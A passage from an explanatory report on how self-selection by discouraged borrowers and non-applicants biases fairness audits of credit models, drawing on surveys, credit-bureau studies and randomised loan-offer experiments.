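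The Federal Reserve Bank of New York runs a separate survey every four months and finds higher application rates. *Credit Access Concerns Persist* (2026), from AFSA, a trade association of lenders, gives a rate of 44% for the year to February 2026, up from 41% for the year to October 2025. One likely reason for the higher rates is that the New York Fed also counts requests for higher card limits and for mortgage refinancing, which come from people who already have credit.

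The 8.5% share of discouraged borrowers in early 2025 was the highest since the series began in 2013. It fell to 7.2% in June and rose to 8% in October, according to EMARKETER. The survey has about 1,300 respondents, so a share near 8% has a margin of error of roughly 1.5 points. Most of this movement could be noise.

If 41% applied and another 8% wanted to but expected a refusal, discouraged borrowers were about one in six of the people who wanted credit. By the formula, applicants' default risk then differs from that of everyone who wanted credit by a sixth of the difference between applicants and discouraged borrowers. If applicants would default at 8% and discouraged borrowers at 20%, the applicants' rate would be 2 percentage points lower than the rate for everyone who wanted credit. The published shares are not split by group, so we can't use them to calculate the error in the gap between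 groups.

The rejection rate for US credit applications fell from a record 24.8% in October 2025 to 15.9% in February 2026, the lowest since June 2021, according to Cyprus Mail's *US credit applications hit four year high as families seek higher limits* (2026). PYMNTS's *Fed Data Shows Consumer Credit Applications at 5-Year High* (2026) reports that by June, applications were at their highest since October 2021. Some discouraged borrowers may have come back after hearing that lenders had become more generous, or people may simply have wanted more credit. Either way, a lender that repeats its audit a year later may be measuring a different mix of people.

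### Who the discouraged borrowers are

Ladeira (2023), in *Discouragement in Consumer Credit Markets*, used the New York Fed survey to study about 12,000 US household heads between 2014 and 2021. The best predictor of discouragement was people's beliefs about their own credit score. Those who thought their score was low were about 27% more likely to avoid applying for credit, other things equal. Once Ladeira controlled for perceived score, the differences in discouragement by race and gender disappeared.

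This suggests that much of the selection due to discouragement depends on something close to what a lender records. Calibration carries over to non-applicants when selection depends on recorded information. Discouragement can still affect groups unequally, because if more people in one group believe their scores are low, more of them will not apply.

People's beliefs about their credit scores are often out of date. In the years before the pandemic, 17% of respondents had never checked their score or credit report, or had not done so for more than two years. Discouraged borrowers were about 6 percentage points more likely to be in this group. In April 2020, the US credit bureaus began to offer free reports weekly instead of yearly. Ladeira estimates that this cut the share of less financially sophisticated households with outdated information by about 10 percentage points, relative to more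 sophisticated ones. If better information leads people to apply, a change at the credit bureaus can alter every lender's applicant pool.

Ladeira also estimated how many discouraged borrowers a card issuer would have approved. Ladeira fitted a model of approval to people who had applied, using characteristics such as debt relative to income and past missed payments, and then applied it to the discouraged borrowers. Lenders rejected 20% of applications in the sample, so Ladeira set the cutoff at the 20th percentile of predicted approval, and 44% of discouraged borrowers scored above it.

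The other 56% fall below a line meant to mark off the weakest fifth, so discouraged borrowers look considerably weaker than applicants on average. But the group is mixed, and many of them misjudged their chances. The 44% may be too high, since Ladeira had only people's survey answers, while a lender sees a full credit file. An older study by the economist Tullio Jappelli, using 1983 data, concluded that lenders would have rejected most discouraged borrowers. Ladeira's 56% is also a majority, so the two results differ only in degree, though Ladeira presents them as a contrast. Both studies estimate approval, and some people whom a lender would approve would still default.

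Survey estimates of how common discouragement is also differ. Ladeira puts it at 13% to 18% of US households in 2019, based on three surveys that include the New York Fed's. The New York Fed's series had never gone above 8.5% as of February 2025, so Ladeira must be counting more broadly. Anyone who puts a discouraged share into the formula should check which survey question it came from, because the choice of question can double the result.

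Much of the other research that Ladeira reviews concerns firms. Ferrando and Mulier, for example, found that companies in the euro area were more often discouraged where applying is costly, and concluded that lenders would have approved a considerable fraction of the discouraged firms. This makes it less likely that only American households are mistakenly discouraged, but a person without savings may not share a company's reasons for avoiding a bank.

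### How much wealth the missing people have

The Survey of Consumer Finances, the Federal Reserve's main survey of household wealth, shows a very large racial gap. Moulton, a researcher at Ohio State University, cites median net wealth in 2019 of $188,200 for white households and $24,100 for Black households. Averages are much higher because a few households are very rich. Federal Reserve (2021), using the same survey, reports averages of about $953,000 for white households, $141,000 for Black households and $192,000 for Hispanic households. The white average was 5.7 times the Black average in 1989 and 6.8 times in 2019.

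These figures cover all households in each group. To estimate the bias, an auditor would want separate figures for applicants, discouraged borrowers and people who did not want credit. The public household-level data from the Survey of Consumer Finances include wealth, credit applications and fear of refusal, so an auditor could calculate those figures.

The direction of the bias depends on how many people have assets, so it can vary with the type of loan. For a small loan, having assets might mean being able to find $2,000 in an emergency. Tanzi reported that 63% of consumers told the New York Fed in February 2025 that they could do this. For a mortgage, it means having enough for a down payment and fees, which far fewer renters have. The same difference in wealth could therefore shrink the measured gap in an audit of car loans and exaggerate it in an audit of mortgages.

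### Reasons for staying away

Someone without a down payment may have an adequate income. McCue (2023) looked for Black and Hispanic renters who earned enough to buy a moderately priced home but lacked the cash needed at closing, and found that $25,000 of assistance would cover the minimum down payment on a government-insured mortgage. Such renters might manage the monthly payments as well as current applicants do, until they face a shortfall they have no savings to cover. Their absence from the applicant pool probably makes applicants look safer than the group they come from, but by less than if the missing renters also had low incomes.

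Most renters, however, earn too little to afford a mortgage. According to Zillow figures in HousingWire's *Gap between Black and white renters who were mortgage ready narrowed*, only 7.8% of Black and 12.5% of white renter families earned enough in 2022 to afford one with 3% down. Help with the down payment alone would bring a small and fairly well-paid part of the missing population into the applicant pool.

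Fear of refusal also removes riskier people, on average, from applicant data, if Ladeira's estimates are right. People who fear prejudice rather than a low score might be as safe as those who apply. Their absence would then cause little bias, unless the least creditworthy are the quickest to give up, as in Longhofer and Peters's model.

Surveys do not always separate people who do not want to borrow from discouraged borrowers. Many people in the first group have savings and would be very safe borrowers, so leaving them out makes applicants look riskier than the population. In PYMNTS's *Fed Data Finds Consumers Want More Credit but Not More Cards*, 43% of consumers without an active credit card said they had never applied for one. PYMNTS interprets this as a sign that people screen themselves out, but some of them may just not want a card. McCue assumes that Black and Hispanic renters would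 buy at most as often as white households with the same income. This is a reasonable upper limit, but it is still a guess about what people want.

The mix of reasons matters even when groups apply at the same rate, as Black and white adults roughly do in the Federal Reserve's survey. Suppose that two groups of 100 people divide as follows (all the numbers are invented):

| | Group A | Group B | Would default |
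|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 33 | 33 | 6% in A, 10% in B |
| Wanted credit but expected refusal | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| No wish to borrow | 62 | 47 | 2% |

The gap in default risk between the two groups is 4 points among applicants. It is about 6 points among everyone who wants credit, because group B has four times as many discouraged borrowers. It is also 4 points among all adults, because people who don't want to borrow have such low default risk that including them lowers the riskier group's average more than the other group's. An audit of applicants would therefore understate the gap among people who want credit by about a third, and would match the gap among all adults only by coincidence.

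### What surveys contain about repayment

A survey can't provide figures like the 20% and 2% in that table, because nobody can report how they would have repaid a loan they never took. The closest data in the Federal Reserve's survey are on student-loan payments. Most federal student loans require no credit check, so approval decisions have little effect on who appears in these data. Among adults who owed a student-loan payment in the month before the survey, 83% of white borrowers and 52% of Black borrowers paid in full, as did 80% of men and 69% of women. The share who paid in full rose with income, from 42% of those with incomes under $25,000 to 92% of those with $100,000 or more.

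A credit model's approvals are unlikely to have produced these large gaps. But a missed payment is not the same as a default, and more than one in ten borrowers who had difficulty repaying did not know how to pay or that they had to. The data are also still affected by self-selection, because only people who chose to study and to borrow have student debt. A car lender could not assume that its own non-applicants would differ by 31 points.

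In 2025, 63% of the survey's respondents agreed to let the Federal Reserve match their answers to their credit reports. For this group, a researcher could compare what people say about applying for credit with how they repay their existing debts, although the 37% who did not agree may also differ in risk.

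## Credit records that cover people outside the applicant pool

Dana never applied for the car loan, but she has a credit card and a phone contract, so a credit bureau probably has a file on her. Credit bureaus collect records of borrowing and repayment from lenders, and of unpaid bills from debt collectors. A researcher with access to these files can see how people like Dana handle the debts they already have. The files don't contain race or parents' income, so the researcher must link the files to other data, such as a census, or estimate the missing details from names and addresses.

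Researchers can use these credit records to study people who never applied for a particular loan. But they then observe repayment of other debts, on other terms, and have to argue that it resembles repayment of the loan in question.

### Missed payments across the population

*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026), first issued as a Census Bureau working paper in 2025, is the broadest study of this kind. It links files from a major credit bureau to census answers and tax returns for over 25 million people. One sample is a random 1% of people who have a Social Security number and appear in the 2000 or 2010 census. The other covers people born between 1978 and 1985 and includes their parents' incomes. The Census Bureau and the credit bureau agreed in advance which Social Security numbers to look for, so anyone without a match has no file at that credit bureau.

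The study's main outcome is delinquency, meaning a payment at least 90 days late. It uses VantageScore 4.0, a credit score from 300 to 850 that predicts whether a person will be that late on any account within two years.

| | Average score in 2020 | Had a delinquency in the four years before age 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 621 | 73% |
| Hispanic | 670 | 50% |
| White | 719 | 36% |
| Asian | 746 | 20% |
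| Parents in the bottom fifth by income | 630 | 62% |
| Parents in the top fifth by income | 740 | 20% |

Delinquency also varies with where people grew up. Among White people from families at the 25th percentile of income, 64% of those raised in Indianapolis had a delinquency, compared with 33% of those raised in Brooklyn. Men and women, however, have almost identical credit scores, so if an audit found a large gap between male and female applicants, selection would be a likely explanation.

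Most of the delinquencies counted in the 73% are not on loans, so a car lender shouldn't read it as a default rate on car loans. Over a two-year period, 36% of Black 30-year-olds had non-medical debts in collection, mostly phone and utility bills, and 24% had medical debts in collection. Only 15% had a delinquency on a credit card, and 10% had one on a car loan.

Income alone explains only about 15% of the 37-point gap between Black and White people, and income and wealth together explain at most about a third of the gaps by race, class and hometown. Bakker and colleagues treat these shares as upper limits, because people with more money probably have other advantages that help them repay.

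This weakens the case that self-selection by assets alone causes a very large distortion. Suppose the population gap in default risk is 9 points, with 3 from assets and 6 from other causes. Suppose also that people decide whether to apply based only on their assets, and that this shrinks the asset part of the gap to about a quarter of its size, as in the earlier example where assets explained the whole gap. An audit of applicants would measure a gap of about 6.7 points, missing a quarter of the population gap instead of the three-quarters missed in the earlier example. It would miss more if the other causes of default also kept people from applying.

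### The gap among people with mortgages

Bakker and colleagues find higher credit scores and smaller racial gaps in scores among people with mortgages than among everyone with a credit file. They don't compare the default gap among everyone with a file to the gap among loan applicants. The table gives median scores, and the mortgage borrowers in it are people who had a mortgage in 2012 but not in 2008.

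| | Whole sample | Recent mortgage borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| White | 743 | 749 |
| Hispanic | 671 | 711 |
| Black | 604 | 670 |
| Gap, White minus Black | 139 | 79 |

The gap among borrowers is a little over half as wide, almost entirely because the Black median is 66 points higher while the White median is only 6 points higher. Selection has raised the riskier group's apparent creditworthiness far more, which is when an audit understates a gap. Other studies of US mortgage applications and loans, which Bakker and colleagues review, find racial gaps of 10 to 60 points, although several use a different score.

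These figures can't separate people who never applied from people whom lenders rejected. They also come from the years after the financial crisis, when lenders were unusually strict, so the difference may be smaller at other times. And a gap in scores reflects an equivalent gap in default risk only if a given score corresponds to the same risk in each group.

### Whether a score means the same risk in each group

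People with the same credit score have different delinquency rates depending on their race and their parents' income, at least in the population as a whole. Bakker and colleagues followed people who had a score of 650 in 2016 through to 2020. Over those four years, 61% of the Black people had a delinquency, compared with 52% of the Hispanic, 47% of the White and 39% of the Asian people. At the same score, the rate was 54% for people whose parents were in the bottom fifth by income and 43% for those whose parents were in the top fifth.

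The scores are therefore not calibrated across groups, and they understate the gaps in delinquency. Bakker and colleagues estimate that the score gap between Black and White people would be about 130 points instead of 100 if the score took account of race. An auditor who used average scores to represent the default risk of non-applicants would repeat this error.

A Federal Reserve study in 2007 reached a similar conclusion from about 200,000 files. The company behind VantageScore found no such problem in 2022, but it used the racial make-up of ZIP codes instead of people's own race. Bakker and colleagues reproduced the company's result with ZIP codes and found that this substitution was the main reason the findings differed. Comparing neighbourhoods presumably misses many differences between people who live in the same one. Auditors who estimate race from addresses could make the same mistake.

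Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, use simulated scores to show that random error alone can cause poor calibration when groups differ in risk, even if the scoring formula has no flaw. Suppose two people both score 650, but one belongs to a group that averages 621 and the other to a group that averages 719. The first person's score is above their group's average, so it is more likely to overstate their creditworthiness, while the second person's is below their group's average and more likely to understate it. The first person is probably the riskier of the two, although the formula treated them identically.

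A different measure of fairness gives the opposite result. Among people who had no delinquency between 2016 and 2020, Black people started with scores averaging 75 points lower than White people's. Yet at any given score, White people were safer than the score implied. When groups differ in risk, no real score can avoid both problems, and neither result settles whether the score is unfair.

Calibration may also be better among mortgage applicants than in the population. According to Bakker and colleagues, a 2024 version of Blattner and Nelson's paper found no sign of miscalibration among applicants. That could happen if, among people with the same score, the riskier members of disadvantaged groups were less likely to apply. But the 2021 version found different default rates at the same score among applicants, so the evidence is unsettled.

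### Default on other loans as a stand-in

Rejected mortgage applicants have no repayment records for the mortgages they were denied, so Blattner and Nelson looked at whether they kept up with their other loans. They used files from the credit bureau TransUnion on about 50 million people, covering 2009 to 2017. They counted a mortgage lender's credit check as an application, and counted it as rejected if no new mortgage appeared within the next three quarters. This rule misclassifies people who withdrew or turned down an offer. Their minority group consists of Black and Hispanic applicants, whom they identified from names and addresses.

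The stand-in for mortgage default is a payment at least 90 days late on a credit card, car loan or home-equity credit line within two years of the application. Among rejected applicants, 91% had at least one credit product, so the method covers most of them.

Blattner and Nelson could test the stand-in on approved applicants, whose mortgage payments they also observed. Of those who fell 90 days behind on another loan, 42% also fell behind on the mortgage, compared with about 4% of the rest. Default elsewhere is a strong warning sign, but the stand-in still missed 65% of the people who fell behind on their mortgages. It classified 94% of borrowers correctly, slightly fewer than a rule predicting no mortgage trouble for anyone would have. Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit*, an account of the study for general readers, describes the two kinds of default as very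 closely correlated, which overstates the link for individual borrowers.

The stand-in is more accurate for gaps between groups than for individual borrowers, because many individual errors cancel out. Blattner and Nelson found a gap between minority and non-minority borrowers of 5.2 points for mortgages and 4.5 points for other loans. The gap between low-income and higher-income borrowers was 6.6 points for mortgages and 7.1 points for other loans.

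The paper's figures also allow a rough estimate of the mortgage gap among all applicants. Among approved minority applicants, 44% of those who defaulted elsewhere fell behind on the mortgage, as did 7% of those who didn't. Among rejected minority applicants, 32% defaulted elsewhere. If the same link holds for them, their risk of falling behind on a mortgage would have been

0.32 × 44% + 0.68 × 7% = 19%.

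The same steps give 12% for rejected non-minority applicants. Lenders approved 37% of minority applicants and 55% of non-minority applicants, and these rates determine the weights for the last row of the table.

| | Non-minority | Minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved: fell behind on the mortgage | 5.1% | 10.3% | 5.2 points |
| Approved: defaulted on another loan | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5 points |
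| Rejected: defaulted on another loan | 22% | 32% | 10 points |
| Rejected: estimated mortgage risk | 12% | 19% | 7 points |
| All applicants: estimated mortgage risk | 8% | 16% | 8 points |

On these numbers, an audit of borrowers would find only about two-thirds of the gap among applicants. The estimate is fragile, partly because the 22% and 32% come from a worked example with a cut-off score of 620 and may leave out rejected applicants below it. More importantly, lenders reject people partly for reasons that a credit file doesn't contain, such as a low income relative to the loan. A rejected applicant with a clean record on a small credit card could be much more likely to fall behind on a mortgage than an approved applicant with the same record. If this were more common in one group, the estimated gap would be wrong.

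Blattner and Nelson's second source of evidence does involve mortgages. Regulators regularly examine how well US banks serve lower-income areas, and banks lend more freely there shortly before an examination, so some people get loans that the bank would have refused at another time. Among the people who got these extra loans, all refinancings, 6.9% of minority and 6.3% of non-minority borrowers fell behind, compared with 5.5% and 4.2% of borrowers on average. The estimated gap of 0.6 points is smaller than the average gap of 1.3, but its standard error is about 3 points, so the true gap could easily be larger. These borrowers were also close to approval anyway, so we may learn little from them about applicants whom no bank would consider.

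### Why scores are less accurate for some groups

Blattner and Nelson were mainly interested in how accurately scores rank people. They measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a worse score than a randomly chosen repayer. Across their full sample of mortgage applicants, with default on other loans as the outcome, VantageScore 3.0 had an AUC of 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants, which is 7% lower. For low-income applicants it was 0.787, which is 9% below the 0.868 for everyone else. These percentages make the gaps look rather small because they are measured from zero, while a coin toss would achieve 0.5. The scores' improvement over a coin toss is about 16% smaller for minority applicants and 22% smaller for low-income applicants.

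This is a gap in a model's accuracy, which can exist even between two groups with the same default risk. One possible cause is that a single model fits the majority and misses patterns specific to smaller groups. Blattner and Nelson tested this explanation by training their own models on data from 364,979 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 items from each credit file. The table shows the AUC of their most accurate type of model, which combines many decision trees.

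| | Non-minority | Minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore 3.0, same applicants | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 |
| One model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 |
| A separate model for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 |
| One model, groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 |

Fitting a separate model to each group made essentially no difference, and neither did giving the groups equal weight. The same items in a credit file predicted default in much the same way in both groups, so a model fitted to one group captured little that the joint model had missed.

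Differences in credit files explain more of the accuracy gap. Scores are less accurate for people with few accounts, a short history or a past default, all of which are more common among minority and low-income applicants. The AUC was about 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. These differences accounted for 46% of the accuracy gap by minority status and 53% of the gap by income. Most of the rest was among people with no past default. A first default seems harder to predict in disadvantaged groups. Adding payday loan records from a specialist bureau didn't help.

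Thin files may matter less outside the applicant pool. Bakker and colleagues found that Black 30-year-olds had an average of 10 accounts, compared with 11 for White 30-year-olds. The difference is larger among mortgage applicants, which could reflect their ages or who applies for a mortgage.

In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) found that their machine-learning model predicted default more accurately than a widely used score for young, low-income and minority borrowers, because it handled poor-quality data better. This is consistent with the null result, since Blattner and Nelson's models had the same advantage. Blattner and Nelson's joint model was more accurate for minority applicants than VantageScore was for non-minority ones, but it improved predictions for both groups by similar amounts, so most of the gap remained. A lender could therefore have good reason to adopt a better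 model even if an audit of accuracy gaps showed little change.

### People and debts missing from the files

In Bakker and colleagues' census data, 9% of people had no credit file at age 30. The share was 6% among Black people and 7% among those whose parents were in the bottom fifth by income. The Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?* reports a claim that VantageScore 4.0 covers 94% of US adults.

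Leaving out people without credit files probably has a modest effect on the measured gap between groups. Suppose that 9% of group A and 6% of group B have no file, and that their default risk is 20 points higher than that of file-holders in the same group. The files then understate group A's risk by 1.8 points and group B's by 1.2, and so understate A's risk relative to B's by 0.6 points. The linked data also omit people who have no Social Security number, were missed by the census, or have a census record that researchers couldn't link. Recent immigrants are likely to be over-represented among them, so these omissions are a greater concern for an audit that compares immigrants with everyone else.

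A person can also have a credit file but no payments to fall behind on. Bakker and colleagues count anyone without a recorded delinquency as having repaid. This includes careful savers who avoid debt and people whom lenders have always refused, so it can make people shut out of credit look safe. Blattner and Nelson count default only for people with an open account, which leaves out those shut out of credit.

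Past refusals also affect credit files, because someone who can't get credit builds up little history. Their score is then less accurate, so a good borrower may struggle to show that they are one. Blattner and Nelson call this credit score hysteresis. Using a model of the mortgage market, they estimated that making scores as precise for minority applicants as for others would raise minority approvals from 37% to 45%, closing about half the gap in approval rates. For low-income applicants, equal precision would raise approvals by less than one percentage point.

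Lenders could also have caused some of one group's missed payments by charging that group more. Bakker and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the gaps, because the gaps emerge in early adulthood and mainly involve phone and utility bills, which have fairly standard terms. This is a good argument about how the gaps begin, but it is weaker for people in their forties, whose files may include years of expensive borrowing.

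Even a complete and accurate credit file for someone who didn't get a loan only shows how they manage without it. Someone who pays a $50 phone bill on time every month may still be unable to afford another $200 a month for a five-year car loan at 8%. A lender can't learn this from the file, because the person has never had to make that payment.

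## Experiments that randomise loan offers or approvals

A credit file can't show how a person would handle a loan they never had, but a lender can offer them one and observe how they handle it. If the lender chooses at random whom to make an offer, what to charge or whom to approve, the groups it compares are alike on average, even in things that nobody recorded, such as savings. What the lender learns depends on which of these steps it randomises.

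A bank that mails loan offers to a random sample of people in a credit bureau's files can compare the files of those who respond with the files of those who don't. If it also randomises the terms, it can measure how they affect who responds. However, it observes repayment of the new loan only for people who take it.

A high interest rate can raise defaults because it attracts riskier borrowers, which economists call adverse selection, or because it makes the loan harder or less worthwhile to repay. A bank can separate these effects by advertising one rate and then, after people have agreed to it, unexpectedly giving a randomly chosen group of them a lower one.

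To find out how rejected applicants would repay, a bank has to lend to some of them. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the bank turns down 400 but then funds 40 of those at random. If 5% of the approved applicants default and 8 of the 40 (20%) do, the default risk of all applicants is about 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%. With only 40 loans, the true rate among rejected applicants could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 35%, and the bank would need a separate sample from each group to measure a gap between groups. The bank can also use such loans to test statistical methods that estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid. None of the trials below randomised approvals, and one that did would still exclude Dana if she never applied.

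### Credit-card mailings

The economist Lawrence Ausubel obtained data on market experiments by a major US card issuer. *Credit Solicitations as Market Experiments in the U.S. Credit Card Industry*, a Kellogg School of Management teaching case based on this work, describes mailings of hundreds of thousands of offers at a time. People who responded to offers with higher interest rates had clearly worse risk profiles than people who responded to lower ones. The higher-rate group also fell behind on payments and went bankrupt more often over the next 27 months.

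The second result could partly reflect the higher rates themselves. *Observing Unobservables* (Karlan and Zinman, 2005) reports Ausubel's argument that this effect must be trivial because the rates differed by at most 8 percentage points a year. On a balance of $2,000, 8 points is about $13 a month, which is small for most people but perhaps not for someone already close to missing a payment.

Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and Liu (2010), in *The Importance of Adverse Selection in the Credit Card Market*, analysed similar trials of preapproved card offers by a large financial institution. Again, people who accepted inferior offers had poorer credit quality. They were also more likely to default, even after controls for recorded risk, demographics and economic shocks. So a model calibrated on people who accepted one offer may understate the risk of people with identical files who accept a worse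 one.

According to Agarwal and colleagues, the pattern arises because riskier people lack alternatives and so are willing to pay more. This can create a gap in default rates between groups if lenders send them different offers. Suppose that half of each group can borrow cheaply elsewhere and would default 4% of the time, while the other half can't and would default 12% of the time. Both groups then have a default risk of 8%. A good offer attracts 2% of each half, so its responders also default at 8%. A worse offer attracts 0.5% of those who can borrow cheaply elsewhere and 1.5% of those who can't, so its responders default at 10%. If group A gets the good offer and group B the worse one, an audit of the responders will find a gap of 2 percentage points that doesn't exist in the population.

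In slides for ABFER, a network of finance researchers in Asia, Agarwal puts the response rate to such mailings at about 0.5%. At that rate, the formula for self-selection implies that the error in a group's measured risk is 99.5% of any difference in risk between responders and non-responders. But the reported defaults are for people who accepted different offers, so they show that a worse offer attracts riskier people. They do not show that people who accept an offer are riskier than those who throw it away.

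### Loan offers in South Africa

*Observing Unobservables* (Karlan and Zinman, 2009), the published version of the 2005 paper, reports the experiment with surprise rates. Karlan and Zinman ran it with a South African company that made small, unsecured loans to low-paid workers, typically $150 for four months at an annual rate of about 200%. In 2003 the company wrote to 57,533 former clients with good repayment records, offering each a loan at a randomly chosen interest rate. Of these, 5,028 (8.7%) applied and 4,348 got a loan.

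After a client had agreed to the advertised rate and the loan officer had approved the loan, software revealed the actual rate, which was lower than advertised in 41% of cases. A randomly chosen 47% of clients then learned that they could keep this rate on new loans for a year if they repaid on time. If clients who had accepted different advertised rates received the same contract, any difference in their repayment had to come from the kinds of people each advertised rate attracted. Among clients who had accepted the same advertised rate, differences in repayment between those charged different actual rates had to come from the effect of the actual rate itself.

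The evidence for adverse selection was weak. Each extra percentage point on the advertised monthly rate raised the share of loans in collection by an estimated 0.7 points, with a standard error of 0.5, against an average of 12%. A 4-point increase, the difference between the company's normal rates for its safest and riskiest clients, would add 2.8 points, but the true figure could be anything from about −1 to 7. IPA's *Identifying Information Asymmetries in a Consumer Credit Market in South Africa*, a summary by the research organisation that carried out the trial, describes this as no effect, although the data don't rule out quite a large one.

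The promise of cheaper future loans had a clearer effect, reducing default by 13% to 21% of the average, depending on the measure. It did not change who borrowed or what they owed on the current loan, so a gap in default between two groups of borrowers can depend partly on how much each group expects to gain from repaying.

The 2005 version reports the results by sex. Higher advertised rates attracted riskier women, but there was no sign of this among men, whose repayment depended instead on the rate they actually paid. Karlan and Zinman estimate that a 4-point cut in the monthly rate would lower the share of months in arrears by 3.2 points among women, because safer women would apply, and by 5.6 points among men, because the loan would be easier to repay or they would have more reason to repay it. Both effects differed significantly between the sexes.

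If the company advertised a rate 4 points higher but charged everyone the old rate, on these estimates women's arrears would rise by 3.2 points relative to men's, even though the population itself had not changed. The exact number deserves little weight, because it comes from one lender and from splitting a sample that showed little selection overall. Karlan and Zinman call the pattern a puzzle. Men might respond more to the rate they are charged because default has milder consequences for them, but in that case high advertised rates should have attracted riskier men too.

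The trial also excluded people who had never borrowed from the company, the group an auditor knows least about. The company normally refused half of its new applicants, and first-time borrowers defaulted about 30% of the time, twice as often as repeat borrowers. Adverse selection was weaker among clients with more past loans, which suggests that it may be stronger among people with none. The company tried to recruit some of these people by mail, but 3,000 letters to people on a purchased list produced one borrower, and another 5,000 produced two.

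The wording of a loan offer, as well as its price, can affect who applies. *Toggling the Defiers to Relax Monotonicity* (2026) reanalyses a South African loan mailing to 58,168 people, very probably the same campaign. Some letters compared the offer with a competitor's loan at 15% a month. Leaving out the comparison might attract some people it would have put off and lose others it would have persuaded. Two letters could therefore get the same response rate from different people, and an auditor who looked only at the number of applications would miss the difference.

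A lender can also avoid selection into contracts by randomising terms after people arrive. In *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026), customers learned their contract terms only after visiting a branch and answering a survey. Of those surveyed, 96.1% borrowed, with no detectable difference in that share between contracts. This is a good way to test a contract, but an auditor can't use it to learn about people who never visit a pawnshop, including those who own nothing to pawn.

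### Loans and grants in Mali

Beaman, Karlan and colleagues (2023), in *Selection into Credit Markets*, studied who borrows when a lender first arrives. A microcredit organisation offered farm loans to women in 88 of 198 villages, chosen at random. The loans averaged $113, and about 21% of households took one in the first season.

In this setting, households with more assets were more likely to borrow. Borrowing households owned livestock worth $1,871 on average, compared with $1,295 for non-borrowing households in the same villages, and they had more land and higher farm profits. This resembles the pattern in which people like Dana stay out of the applicant pool.

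Once households had made their decisions, the researchers gave $140 grants to randomly chosen households. In villages without loans, anyone could get a grant, and it raised farm profit by an average of $43 that season. In villages with loans, only non-borrowers could get one, and it raised their profit by nothing (the estimate is −$0.28). Because the villages were alike on average, about 21% of households in the villages without loans would also have borrowed if they could. The effect *x* of a grant on these would-be borrowers therefore satisfies

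43 = 0.21 × *x* + 0.79 × (−0.28),

which gives about $205 per grant, or $146 per $100. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of $71 per $100, but it suggests that the people who borrowed had much better uses for the money.

This is the same weighted average as the one for default risk, solved for the people who take part instead of those who don't. But the method doesn't transfer to default. Everyone accepted the grants, so the researchers could observe what non-borrowers did with money, but nobody can default on a grant. To measure non-borrowers' default risk this way, a researcher would have to get them to take loans they don't want. Very generous terms might persuade most of them, but changing the terms would also change the default risk.

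Some poor farmers evidently had profitable plans but still didn't borrow. Among non-borrowers, poorer households gained more from the grants than richer ones did, while in the villages without loans, richer households gained more. Beaman and colleagues can't tell whether these women chose not to borrow or their neighbours kept them from borrowing, because the village associations that handed out the loans kept no record of applications or refusals.

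The lender recorded no defaults in either season, but it tracked repayment only by group, so other members may have covered payments for a woman who couldn't make them. All the borrowers were women, so repayment also can't be compared by sex.

### Enquirers of different races

Lenders can influence who applies for a loan. For *Matched-Pair Testing in Small Business Lending Markets* (2024), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Department of Justice sent pairs of testers, one Black and one white, to 50 bank branches in Fairfax County, Virginia, and Nassau County, New York. The testers posed as owners of similar, well-qualified small businesses and asked about loans.

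The researchers scored each visit on 16 kinds of behaviour that might encourage or discourage an application. White testers averaged 9.56 and Black testers 8.80. The white tester had the higher score in 21 pairs and the Black tester in 15. In one pair, a bank employee told the white tester that he qualified for a loan, but told the Black tester that he didn't and suggested a government office instead.

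The evidence that Black testers received less encouragement is only suggestive. The CFPB tested only for worse treatment of Black testers and obtained a p-value of 0.03. A test for a difference in either direction would give about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The CFPB detected no difference in basic politeness, how much information the banks requested or whether they followed up.

*CFPB Study Confirms Advocates’ Findings*, by the fair-lending advocacy group NCRC, stresses that banks expressed interest in lending to 40% of white testers and 23% of Black testers, even though the Black testers had slightly better finances on paper. This large difference seems to come from a single survey question. The CFPB compared more than 70 such questions and warned that some would show a difference by chance.

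A clearer result is that bank employees brought up products the tester hadn't asked for, such as business credit cards, with 59% of Black testers and 39% of white testers. An owner who takes a home-equity loan instead of a business loan will be missing from an audit of business lending, much as payday borrowers are missing from audits of banks.

How discouragement changes a measured gap depends on whether safer or riskier owners give up. The testers were all well qualified, so the study doesn't show whether banks discourage weaker applicants more. It also didn't measure whether real owners would have gone on to apply, and most testers of both races felt encouraged overall.

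### How adverse selection and fear of refusal combine

In the card trials, worse terms attracted riskier people, but in Mali poorer households stayed away. These results are compatible because a preapproved offer largely removes the fear of refusal, so the person who gets it mainly has to decide whether the credit is worth the price. Dana might accept an expensive card that a neighbour with savings would throw away, yet never ask a bank for a car loan for fear of refusal.

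Adverse selection counteracts the tendency of applicants to look safer than their group, but it doesn't necessarily widen the gap between groups. In the original example, people with assets default 5% of the time and people without assets default 20% of the time. In group A, 80% of people have assets, compared with 50% in group B. Suppose an expensive preapproved offer attracts 2% of people with assets and 10% of people without.

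| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 8.0% | 12.5% | 4.5 points |
| Ordinary applicants (90% with assets apply, 10% without) | 5.4% | 6.5% | 1.1 points |
| People who accept the expensive offer | 13.3% | 17.5% | 4.2 points |

Both groups look about 5 points riskier than they are, but the measured gap between them is nearly right because the two errors almost cancel. The errors wouldn't cancel if the proportions of wealthy people were different, or if one group reacted more strongly to price, as women did in South Africa.

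None of these trials measures the net effect of selection on the gap in default risk between groups in the whole population. Card issuers choose their mailing lists from credit files, so randomisation starts only after they have left out people who look too risky or have no file. Even a very large mailing can produce few defaults in a smaller group. At a response rate of 0.5%, 200,000 letters bring in 1,000 customers. If an eighth of them were Black and 10% of those Black customers defaulted, the lender would have about 12 defaults from which to estimate Black customers' risk.

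## Audits of real lending data

Most auditors can't run randomised experiments, so they use records that lenders and regulators already keep. Each audit therefore covers only people who had reached a particular stage between wanting a loan and repaying it.

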